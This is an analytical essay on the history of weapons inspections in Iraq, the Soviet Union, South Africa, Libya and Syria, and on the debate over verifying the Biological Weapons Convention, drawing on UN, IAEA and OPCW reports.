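Iraq gave inspectors access more readily than information. Its declaration of December 2002 ran to more than 12,000 pages but contained little new evidence about the old weapons. UNMOVIC asked to interview 28 people without Iraqi officials present, and at first all of them refused. Iraq named fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its whole chemical weapons programme, although UNMOVIC's files listed more than 325 people at the main plant alone.

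The IAEA told the Security Council in January, February and March that it had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and it had no unresolved disarmament issues left over from 1998. UNMOVIC had found no banned chemical or biological weapons programme either, but it still had its 29 groups of open questions. On 7 March Blix told the Council that Iraq had become more cooperative and that the key remaining tasks would take months, not weeks or years (Acronym Institute, *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*). CNN (2003) reported Blix's remark that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

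UNMOVIC then drafted a work programme with twelve key tasks. By the time Blix presented it to the Council on 19 March, the inspectors had left Iraq.

### The search after the invasion

American military teams with more than 900 specialists searched over 230 suspect sites during the fighting and found no working weapons. According to *What Happened to Saddam's Weapons of Mass Destruction?* in Arms Control Today, the Iraq Survey Group, which replaced them, had more than 1,400 specialists. The group could also question captured officials and read the fallen government's files.

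The group's main report, which Charles Duelfer presented in 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible signs that it had made any since. It found that the nuclear weapons programme had also ended in 1991, and it found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles. However, it judged that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended.

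So Iraq's central claim, that it had destroyed the weapons in 1991, was broadly true, though some of the details were probably false. Iraq had always said that it destroyed its stocks of biological agent at Al Hakam, the plant that made most of the agent. But UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) also lists Radwaniyah as a suspected dump site. If agent was dumped there, the inspectors were right to disbelieve Iraq's account of the anthrax, although they wrongly presumed that Iraq might still have some.

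The Iraq Survey Group recovered 53 old chemical munitions, and the New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991. Many were rusty or empty, but some still contained dangerous agents and injured the soldiers who handled them.

A paper that UNMOVIC sent to the UN Security Council (2004) suggests how Iraq could have lost track of so many. The chemical weapons plant had sent its munitions to ordinary ammunition depots and airbases, which passed them on to artillery and air force units. Iraq had also bought large numbers of similar shells and rockets for conventional use, so the chemical ones could easily get mixed in with them. The 5,000 are about 4% of the munitions that Iraq said it had in January 1991. They show that UNMOVIC was right not to certify that everything was gone, although they were not the active arsenal that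 the invading governments had described.

### Did the inspections work?

Frank Ronald Cleminson, a former UNSCOM inspector who became an UNMOVIC commissioner, argued in Arms Control Today in 2003 that the UN and Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons by the mid-1990s, and that monitoring, sanctions and import controls had kept Iraq from rebuilding. He wrote that Washington had then abandoned "a very successful UN inspection program".

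Other arms control scholars disagreed, and by 2011 they were arguing that critics of the war had drawn the wrong lesson. They thought the critics wrongly credited inspectors with verifying before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and expected more certainty from inspections than inspections can provide.

The sceptics are right that inspectors had not established by March 2003 that Iraq was free of chemical and biological weapons. UNMOVIC never said that it was, and two weeks before the war it still reported a strong presumption that Iraq had not destroyed all its anthrax. The critics' account fits the IAEA much better, because the IAEA had correctly told the Security Council that it saw no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

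A few more months of inspections would not have settled the accounting. Blix thought that Iraq would have cooperated more, but that many items might have remained unaccounted for. More searching could have made hidden stockpiles seem increasingly unlikely, but it could not have recovered the missing records or reconstructed engine parts that had been melted into ingots. The Iraq Survey Group had far more people and access to the defeated government's files, yet UNMOVIC still reported some uncertainty in 2007.

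Cleminson's argument is stronger on whether Iraq was rebuilding its arsenal. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, about 40,000 munitions and 411 tonnes of chemical agents, and the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had replaced them. The missile work between 1998 and 2002 also supports the argument, because Iraq broke the range limit while the inspectors were away and was destroying the missiles within about three months of their return. However, sanctions, import controls and the threat of invasion also constrained Iraq at the time, and nobody can say how it would have behaved with inspections alone.

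Blix also observed that UNSCOM had hardly ever found a weapon that Iraq had concealed, a pattern that he said had "escaped attention". Iraq had declared nearly everything that the inspectors destroyed, and they had destroyed the vast majority of it by the end of 1994. A sceptic could conclude that the inspectors were poor at finding hidden weapons, but they would also have found little in years of searching if Iraq had few weapons left.

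Blix expected that without the war, containment would have continued, with inspectors staying in Iraq to watch for new weapons work while questions about the old weapons remained open. This would probably have kept Iraq from rebuilding for as long as it lasted. But the Security Council would have had to keep up the pressure for years, and Blix worried that it would tire of doing so and become less vigilant.

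## Biological weapons: facilities with innocent uses

In 2003, UNMOVIC was most suspicious about Iraq's anthrax. Most of that anthrax came from a plant called Al Hakam, which UN inspectors had first visited in September 1991. They examined the equipment, took samples that tested negative, and went back in 1992 and 1993. Iraq did not admit what the plant was for until July 1995.

Nuclear inspectors have advantages that biological inspectors lack. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are rare, hard to make and easy to recognise, and they shed particles that can survive years of cleaning. A state needs kilograms of them for a bomb and has to store them. Biological weapons start with organisms that multiply, and the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines and beer.

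### Equipment, seed stocks and storage

UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) describes all biological production equipment as dual-use, with no features that point unambiguously to weapons. Chemical weapons and missiles, by contrast, require some ingredients or parts that have no other purpose. UNSCOM therefore had to monitor a wide range of biological sites. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995), it covered 79 sites in Iraq, including 35 research centres and universities and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Only five of the 79 were known to have played a significant part in the weapons programme.

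With so many innocent sites, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants that could grow bacteria in bulk and one of them works on weapons. If inspectors have an 80% chance of suspecting the weapons plant and a 5% chance of suspecting each innocent one, they will suspect about 50 innocent plants and probably the weapons plant. Each suspicion then has a less than 2% chance of being right.

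Inspectors also had trouble accounting for seed stocks, the small cultures from which a laboratory grows larger amounts. Iraq told inspectors that it had imported 103 vials of bacteria and used 13 of them, and it handed over the other 90 unopened. The inspectors could count the unopened vials, but UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for everything grown from the opened ones, because Iraq could have distributed it all over the country.

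The method that worked in South Africa, comparing the uranium-235 entering a plant with the amount leaving it, is less reliable for biological weapons. Bacteria grow, so inspectors can infer little from the amount a state destroyed about whether it kept some. The IAEA's "significant quantity" also has no useful biological equivalent, because a single vial could be enough to start again.

A state does not need to keep a large stock of a biological agent if it can make more later, and it may not need a dedicated factory either. For about ten weeks before the Gulf War, Iraq used a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, in Baghdad, for weapons work. The plant needed only minor changes, and Iraq later gave it back to the agriculture ministry.

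### Visits that found nothing

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) recounts that from June to August, before the first biological inspectors arrived, Iraq cleaned up the sites where it had made the weapons. Iraq removed documents, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories. It told the inspectors only about military research at Salman Pak, a site that coalition aircraft had already bombed.

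Al Hakam had survived the war undamaged. Iraq had built it in the desert in 1988 without foreign contractors and ordered its equipment in the name of other organisations. The coalition did not know what it was. Iraq now presented it as a civilian animal feed plant.

The inspectors who went there in September 1991 were suspicious. They reported air defences around the perimeter, bunker-style buildings and a weak economic case for the feed. But the plant had very little protection against leaks of dangerous germs, and the inspectors, who were experts on biological weapons, judged it by the safety standards they knew and assumed that nobody would produce such germs there. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination.

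Inspectors at the Al Dawrah vaccine plant recognised that its equipment could make biological agents, but they concluded that the plant was legitimate because they saw no changes to its original design. They did not take extensive samples there before 1995. They also checked sites that foreign governments had named as suspicious, but none of these turned out to have been part of the programme. The governments had not named Al Hakam or Al Dawrah.

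In October 1991, inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty biological bombs, mistaking them all for chemical weapons even though some had black stripes and a different internal coating.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Growth medium is the mixture of nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its information on Iraq's biological work and tried to draw up a material balance for the medium Iraq had bought, according to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's collection of extracts from UN reports. UNSCOM gave the figures in a United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995).

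A state import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988. Iraq said this was for hospitals, which use medium to diagnose infections. By Iraq's own figures, however, its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

| Growth medium bought in 1988 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
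| Imported | About 39 |
| Found in storage | About 22 |
| Most that hospitals could have used from 1988 to 1994 | 1.4 |
| Left without a plausible civilian use | More than 15 |

The packaging was wrong for hospitals too. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally receive it in packs of a kilogram or less. This medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and the order left out the types that hospitals used most. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. But UNSCOM learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, and the health ministry had kept buying its usual small packs throughout.

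Iraq said the missing 17 tonnes of growth medium had gone to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the records. That would mean none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had sent the looted hospitals replacements, although tonnes of the same medium were in storage. Iraq produced some delivery documents, but then admitted it had "recreated" them.

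UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. In March it submitted a new declaration describing a defensive research programme with a staff of ten. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and had produced two agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated that denial in a formal declaration on 4 August. On 17 August, after Hussein Kamel's defection, it withdrew the declaration and said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. (UNMOVIC later gave the number of bombs as 157.) In 1996 Iraq demolished Al Hakam under UN supervision.

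The growth medium exposed Iraq's weapons programme because Iraq could not destroy all the evidence. It could scrub tanks and burn its own papers, but its foreign suppliers also had records. The inspectors also had an easier question to answer than at Al Hakam, where they had tried to work out what the equipment was for and an innocent use was always possible. With the medium, they could compare the amount Iraq had bought with the amount its hospitals needed, and each excuse Iraq offered gave them more details to check.

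Visits still helped. Kraatz-Wadsack, in *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, says the monitoring team she worked with found the 22 tonnes in storage. She puts Iraq's total imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes, which would leave 20 missing. UNSCOM also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis before it confronted the government. Sampling worked much better once inspectors knew where to look. In 1996 they found raised levels of anthrax spores at the places in Al Hakam where Iraq said it had dumped its stocks.

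The balance was strong evidence that Iraq had grown bacteria on a large scale, but it could not show how much agent Iraq had made or whether any had gone into weapons. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures in its July 1995 draft to account for the missing medium. In January 1999 the inspectors told the Security Council that they could not present a material balance for the biological programme because there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance" (United Nations, 1999). The method worked partly because Iraq's civilian demand was so small. In a country with a large vaccine industry, 39 tonnes of medium might not have looked odd.

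### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the Biological Weapons Convention's depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty. In 1973, a year after the treaty opened for signature, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed and produced biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western intelligence services had collected a lot of evidence of it by the mid-1980s, but American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989.

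Gorbachev invited an American and British team to visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002) describes what followed. (David Kelly was a British biological weapons inspector, not the Robert Kelley who inspected South Africa's nuclear programme.) The two sides spent so long negotiating the arrangements that Soviet officials had time to clean up and invent cover stories. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories by claiming there was a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their grinding machines were for salt.

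Gorbachev had attached no conditions to his invitation, but Soviet negotiators soon asked for visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. It saw derelict bunkers and filling lines from the weapons programme the United States had ended in 1969, and claimed that the Americans were keeping them in reserve.

The Soviet suspicions may have been partly sincere. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who describe an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the American programme had never stopped.

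After the Soviet Union broke up, the US, UK and Russian governments tried to set firmer terms for the visits. In a joint statement in September 1992, they reported that Russia had ended offensive research, closed its testing site and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. Russia also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Access to military sites depended on procedures that the three governments still had to negotiate.

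The process began with an inquiry that President Yeltsin ordered into Pasechnik's old institute. American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on there at the time, but the observers found the inquiry superficial.

American and British experts visited four more sites in 1993 and early 1994. The agreement allowed only four visits in a round, which led to an argument over what counted as one site. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors were also worried about other organisations at the same location. Russia treated these as separate sites on legal grounds, so the visitors could inspect them only by giving up a visit somewhere else.

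At three of the four Russian sites, the visitors saw signs of weapons work since 1975, including hardened buildings for large-scale production and space for weapons-filling lines. The buildings also had more protection against leaks than their current work required. This made the visitors suspicious, whereas inspectors at Al Hakam had decided that the plant was probably harmless because it had too little protection. Both inferences were reasonable, but neither is reliable without other evidence about the site, which the visitors in Russia had from defectors and satellites.

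### The dispute over return visits

Russian teams made return visits in early 1994 to a government animal disease laboratory, a British company called Evans Medical and two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, had been a biological weapons plant in the Second World War, and what remained of it clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Evans Medical, with help from government advisers, handled the Russians' requests comfortably and showed that it had done nothing forbidden.

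The United States and Britain thought they were investigating a violation, so they saw no need for equal numbers of visits. Russia wanted the same rights as the countries inspecting it. Kelly argues that reciprocity damaged confidence in the process, because it drew attention away from Russia and let Moscow make counter-accusations. But he concedes that it kept the process going, and it probably helped persuade the directors of secret institutes to accept foreign visitors.

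Military sites were a bigger obstacle. In April 1994 a British minister told Parliament that experts had visited five sites since the agreement, none of them military (Hansard, 1994). At talks that month, the United States and Britain gave a confidential account of their old weapons programmes, but Russia gave nothing comparable. Russia's presentation in October fell well short of what the others expected. The talks dwindled after 1995 and ended with a letter from Russia's foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state did not answer.

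The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites he knew, and they encouraged Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Some equipment at Obolensk was destroyed, though Kelly is unsure how much the visits contributed to the changes at Russian sites. No outsider has established what happened in the military laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and think Russia may still have parts of an offensive programme.

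### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa let nuclear inspectors into every site they asked to see, but no international team verified that Project Coast, its secret chemical and biological weapons programme, had ended. Heinonen (2016) writes in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons programs* that the country developed biological weapons in the 1980s and reportedly used them, although it had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975.

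The difference was partly institutional. When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had to accept inspections by the IAEA, which already had trained staff and methods. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Much of what the public knows about Project Coast comes from South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era. The commission could learn from its hearings what people had done, but the hearings could not replace an inventory of cultures and equipment.

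### The protocol that failed

In September 1991 the Convention's members set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to find ways of checking whether a state was keeping biological agents of types or in quantities that had no peaceful justification. The group began meeting in March 1992. By the end of 1993 it had assessed 21 measures, including inspections, sampling and declarations, and it favoured using several in combination (*Annotation for Germ Gambits*). Inspectors in Iraq soon showed how this could work by combining import records with interviews and site visits.

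Governments then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations to the Convention. In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin issued a *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention*, which called for a legally binding agreement "at the earliest possible date". A full draft existed by 2001, but the United States rejected it that July. American criticisms were well known, but few governments had expected the United States to reject the whole negotiating format as well, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau's *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (2002).

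The United States argued that the protocol would not catch violators. According to openDemocracy, an inspection of a biotechnology plant may be inconclusive because a weapons programme and a legitimate business need much the same things. The Convention also permits research on defences against biological weapons, so secret work at a military laboratory does not prove a violation. The United States also feared that inspections would expose commercial secrets and its own biodefence work. Kelly believes the drug industry's anger over the visits to Pfizer contributed to the rejection.

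There may have been less principled reasons. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote a retrospective account in which the protocol "was never a priority objective for senior political leadership" in the US government.

Rissanen (2002), who monitored the negotiations in Geneva, replied that the United States had weakened its own case by accusing other countries of cheating. Without a verification system, countries had no agreed way to investigate such accusations, which were likely to remain unresolved. American officials proposed national criminal laws, voluntary clarification and investigations that would not cover facilities. Rissanen considered these inadequate, partly because the country under investigation would control the area that investigators could examine.

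American biodefence work supported arguments both for and against inspections. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on secret American research that came close to the Convention's limits. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to other members. An inspector could easily have mistaken such research for a weapons programme, which was one of the US government's worries. But without inspections, other governments could make the same mistake and would have no way to check.

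### Deterrence and false reassurance

Supporters argue that inspections would deter governments from starting a programme. Kraatz-Wadsack points out that nobody has found evidence that Iraq did banned biological work while UNSCOM's biological monitoring was running, from 1995 to 1998. In her view, unannounced visits by inspectors based in the country were the most powerful tool.

Iraq's biological record is weaker evidence than it seems that monitoring deters violations. Nobody has found evidence that Iraq resumed biological weapons work without monitoring either, whether from 1991 to 1994, before monitoring began, or from 1998 to 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Sanctions may have been enough to prevent it, and after 1996 Iraq no longer had its main plant. The missile programme is better evidence of deterrence, because Iraq resumed forbidden missile work when the inspectors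 left.

Opponents worry that a state could pass its inspections and use the result as cover. Something like this happened at Al Dawrah, where inspectors approved a plant that had made weapons agents months before their first visit. UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and a protocol that most governments could accept would have given inspectors much less power. A visit that found nothing under such a protocol would have been weak evidence of innocence, but the government would probably have presented it as proof.

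But a visit that finds nothing can still be useful later. The 1991 team at Al Hakam did not clear the plant and wrote down what looked odd, and UNSCOM could use those observations when it reviewed the evidence in 1994. A protocol would probably have been most useful if it had built up such a record over many years, with declarations that inspectors could compare with suppliers' sales. Occasional short visits on their own would have caught few violators and might well have reassured people too much.

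Governments returned to the subject in December 2022, when the Convention's members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen the treaty, including compliance and verification measures. Two years later, the group could not agree even on less contentious plans for new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention, using an AI verification system. As of late 2026, the Convention still has no verification protocol or inspectorate. Its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

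## Disclosure by the state itself: Libya and Syria

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it had been running secret weapons programmes, and the next day it asked the IAEA to come and check. Libyan officials took inspectors to the buildings and let them question the engineers, whereas Iraq had taken four years to admit what its Al Hakam plant was for.

A state that discloses its own weapons programme spares inspectors most of the search. It also has less reason to lie, since by lying it could lose whatever it hoped to gain from disclosure. But it still decides what to declare. Libya's account of its nuclear programme had gaps but has held up, while its chemical declaration left out about 500 artillery shells filled with mustard agent.

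### Nine months of secret talks

In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that they wanted to discuss their country's weapons. Secret talks with Britain and the United States continued until December. For the first seven months, no British or American specialist saw a Libyan weapons site.

In early October, American and British intelligence services had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port. It was carrying thousands of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia to Libya. About two weeks later, Libya let in the first team of specialists. Whether the seizure changed Gaddafi's mind or only hurried him is still disputed. Either way, the Libyans now knew that the Americans and British could check their account against a supplier's shipment.

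The parts came from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who also supplied Iran and North Korea. Western intelligence services knew a lot about Libya's dealings with Khan, but Kelley recalls that they were surprised when Libya handed over drawings and instructions for building a nuclear bomb, which the network had also provided.

An American aircraft took the drawings and the most sensitive parts to the United States in January 2004, and a ship followed with much more equipment in March. The Americans also took the machine tools Libya had bought to make more centrifuges, and a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas. The IAEA had no secure place to keep bomb designs, so it left them in American custody but kept ownership. Foreign governments trusted Libya much less than South Africa, which had kept its highly enriched uranium.

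Removing the equipment made it harder for Libya to restart its weapons programme. The removal could not show whether Libya had other equipment, so inspectors still had to check its declaration.

### A search based on the bomb drawings

Kelley and a French colleague, both trained as nuclear weapon engineers, studied the drawings and worked out which machines and explosives Libya would need to build the device. They then looked for these items at about 20 sites, including universities, explosives plants and missile factories. The search took about 30 person-days.

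The search was friendly but had obvious limits. The inspectors chose sites jointly with the Libyan science board that had run the weapons programme, and travelled in government cars with government drivers, so they could not make surprise visits. They noticed that everything Libya had declared to them was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli. There were rumours of North Koreans at al-Kufrah, in the far south-east, but the inspectors had no outside information that would have made checking the rumours a priority.

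In the missile factories they found vacuum furnaces that Libya could have adapted to melt uranium for a bomb, though nobody was using them for that. The IAEA soon dropped the factories from its routine inspections because they handled no nuclear material. Kelley thinks this was a mistake, and he seems to be right. Because of the same rule, the agency had failed to notice the Malaysian factory, which exported centrifuge parts with false papers describing them as ordinary machine parts.

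### Checking Libya's story against its suppliers

Libya had bought nearly all its nuclear technology abroad, so people outside the country knew what it had ordered. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes how inspectors interviewed members of the Khan network and compared Libya's account with payment records, shipping papers and letters from manufacturers.

These checks exposed omissions in the timeline Libya had supplied in December 2003, which mentioned no contact with the network before 1995. In early 2007, members of the network told the IAEA that the contacts had begun earlier. Libya then acknowledged that Khan had offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, and that the two sides had made a deal after meetings in 1989 and 1991. Much of the equipment Libya ordered at that time had stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists had seen it there,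 so the agency had witnesses who were not party to the sale.

The timeline also left out two boxes of microfiches with designs for four nuclear plants. One plant would have separated about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb. Inspectors traced some of the engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. Their employer had told them the job was secret and the plants had to suit a hot, dry climate, but had not named the customer. The most sensitive parts of the designs were missing, and the numbering of the boxes suggested there had once been more. Libya said it had received nothing else, and inspectors found no trace of the plants themselves.

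The IAEA called a statement "consistent" with its findings if the statement fitted everything the agency knew. It called a statement "not inconsistent" with its findings if it had too little information to confirm the statement but knew of nothing credible against it.

| What Libya said | How the IAEA checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of enriched uranium had arrived on foreign equipment | Swipes from centrifuge parts that Pakistan supplied for comparison | Consistent |
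| It had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but received no rotating parts for them | Equipment, samples, interviews, payment and shipping papers | Consistent |
| It had received about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride from the network | Interviews with both sides, who had discussed 20 tonnes | Not inconsistent |
| Its first attempt to build centrifuges, before 1992, had failed | Leftover parts, samples, interviews and a few documents | Not inconsistent |
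| It had done no work on the bomb design | Visits to military institutes and workshops | Not inconsistent |

The supplier check has the same strength as the growth medium figures in Iraq, but it covers only what suppliers sold and are willing to discuss. Members of a smuggling ring may understate their sales to protect themselves. The check is also much weaker for documents than for machines, because the network kept much of its sensitive information in electronic form, and copying a file does not reduce the supplier's stock.

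### Why the IAEA treated the file as routine

In September 2008 the IAEA told its board that the issues it had reported on Libya were no longer outstanding and that it would apply routine safeguards there. By then it had verified the declared nuclear material, and Libya had corrected its reports. The Additional Protocol had been in force for two years, and Libya had given more access than it required. Inspectors had found no sign of work on a weapon.

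Overall, the IAEA described Libya's account only as "not inconsistent". The agency could not fully reconstruct the programme and still did not know where the uranium hexafluoride had come from. Kelley later wrote that North Korea had produced it from Pakistani uranium. The IAEA's report also did not conclude that Libya had no undeclared material or activities, although the agency drew that broader conclusion later.

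UNMOVIC kept similar questions open in Iraq for years. The IAEA could be more relaxed about Libya, partly because Libya had cooperated and partly because closing the file did not end inspections. Safeguards continue for as long as a state belongs to the treaty, so inspectors could keep asking about the missing microfiches during ordinary visits.

Kelley is less complimentary about Libya's cooperation and says it stopped quickly once sanctions were lifted. The IAEA's report shows that Libya was still supplying information in 2007 and 2008. Both accounts may be fair, since Libya supplied much of this later information after inspectors had learned of it from somebody else.

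### The mustard shells

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard, more than 1,300 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons and some 3,500 empty aerial bombs. OPCW inspectors watched bulldozers crush the bombs. Libya began destroying the mustard in 2010 and was about halfway through when the equipment broke down in February 2011, just before the uprising against Gaddafi.

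In November 2011, weeks after Gaddafi's death, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons missing from the 2004 declaration. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012. At Libya's request, they also examined other munitions and identified more chemical shells, which Libya then declared. The hidden stock came to about 500 artillery shells and a few aerial bombs, holding between one and two tonnes of mustard.

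British, American and OPCW experts had examined Libya's chemical weapons in 2003 and 2004, but they had little to compare the declaration with. Khan's associates knew about the centrifuges, but Libya had made its mustard agent domestically, at a plant called Rabta, so no foreign seller could say how much there should be. American officials suspected in 2011 that Iran had supplied the empty shells. Iran denied it, and if the suspicion was right, Iran had strong reason not to disclose what it had supplied.

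The one warning sign was a US Defense Department estimate that Rabta had made up to 100 tonnes of chemical agents, four times as much as the mustard Libya declared. But the estimate was rough, and Libya's declaration could have been correct. A search of the country would have been unlikely to succeed without a tip, because five hundred shells fit on two or three lorries and look much like the ordinary shells in any army depot.

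The shells had little military value. A battery of six guns firing three rounds a minute would use up 500 in under half an hour, and mustard is far less deadly than nerve agents to soldiers with masks and protective suits. But the shells were more important than their tonnage suggests, because Libya had declared only bulk mustard and empty bombs, while the shells it kept back were ready to fire. They could have done great harm to a town without gas masks, though Gaddafi's forces do not appear to have used them in the civil war.

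### Syria's declaration under threat

Syria disclosed its chemical weapons because it expected an American attack. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to disarm Syria instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them ingredients for nerve agents.

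By June 2014, all of Syria's declared chemical stockpile had left the country, during a civil war. No inspectorate had ever removed so much so quickly from a country at war. An American crew neutralised the most dangerous chemicals aboard a ship in the Mediterranean, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

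Inspectors could not confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. Samples from military research sites contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared there. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, often after inspectors found a problem with the previous version. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the inspectors raised 26 issues over twelve years and resolved seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have failed to declare.

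Even a small omission from a stockpile this large is dangerous. One per cent of 1,300 tonnes is 13 tonnes, and that much sarin would fill more than 200 of the larger rockets fired at Ghouta, which held about 56 litres each, or roughly 60 kilograms of sarin.

Government forces used sarin again in March and April 2017. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW compared samples from Khan Shaykhun, the town attacked in April, with the sarin ingredient that Syria had surrendered in 2014. The impurities matched, and the investigators concluded that the sarin had very probably been made from Syria's original stock of that ingredient. By surrendering the ingredient, Syria had given laboratories a reference sample that later helped to expose the government's lie.

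Chlorine was harder to control because it has many civilian uses, such as treating water, and a state has to declare it only if it is meant for a weapon. Removing Syria's declared stockpile could not have prevented chlorine attacks such as the one in Douma in April 2018, which Flatoff (2026) notes in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites used for the March 2017 attacks, list its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights. Assad's government and Russia rejected the accusations throughout.

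### What inspectors found after Assad

Assad fell in December 2024. The new government invited the OPCW in, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. They took samples, interviewed former weapons experts and collected documents. Global Issues reports that Syria's UN ambassador has counted 32 visits and more than 60,000 pages of documents.

Even with the government's help, progress was slow. Inspectors had worked for fourteen months and visited more than 20 places before they reported finding undeclared munitions in May 2026. By then they had also found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, and a second round of samples had revealed another. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before anyone could establish what was in them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March 2026 the OPCW had to withdraw its staff because of the war with Iran.

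The May find came from the northern coast and central Syria. Syrian teams working with the OPCW found more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with raw ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the authorities arrested 18 people over the programme, including senior military and technical officials.

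ThePrint reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September about another production facility, a newly discovered nerve-agent ingredient and more empty munitions that had come to light over the summer. The 42 bombs whose destruction inspectors had verified in August belonged to the treaty's category for unfilled munitions and related equipment. In November the authorities destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, as Shatta (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

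These finds are small compared with the 1,300 tonnes of 2014, but they are serious given that a single bomb killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun during Syria's war.

The search is far from over. France told the Security Council in June that the find was only beginning to reveal the hidden programme. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible. One reason he gave was Israel's bombing of chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. Israel attacked the sites to keep the weapons from extremists, but may have destroyed evidence too.

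The OPCW's rules had required Syria to resolve every open issue before regaining its rights, but in November 2025 the member states let the Executive Council decide on the basis of progress instead. The council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, on a proposal by Qatar with 66 co-sponsors, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). As with Libya's nuclear programme, governments accepted good cooperation before the accounting was complete. They probably had little choice, if even Syria's cooperative new government doubts that it can be completed.

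### What a new government can reveal

Inspectors seldom learn whether they were right. They can find out after a change of government, because the new leaders control the old archives and depots and often have good reason to expose their predecessors.

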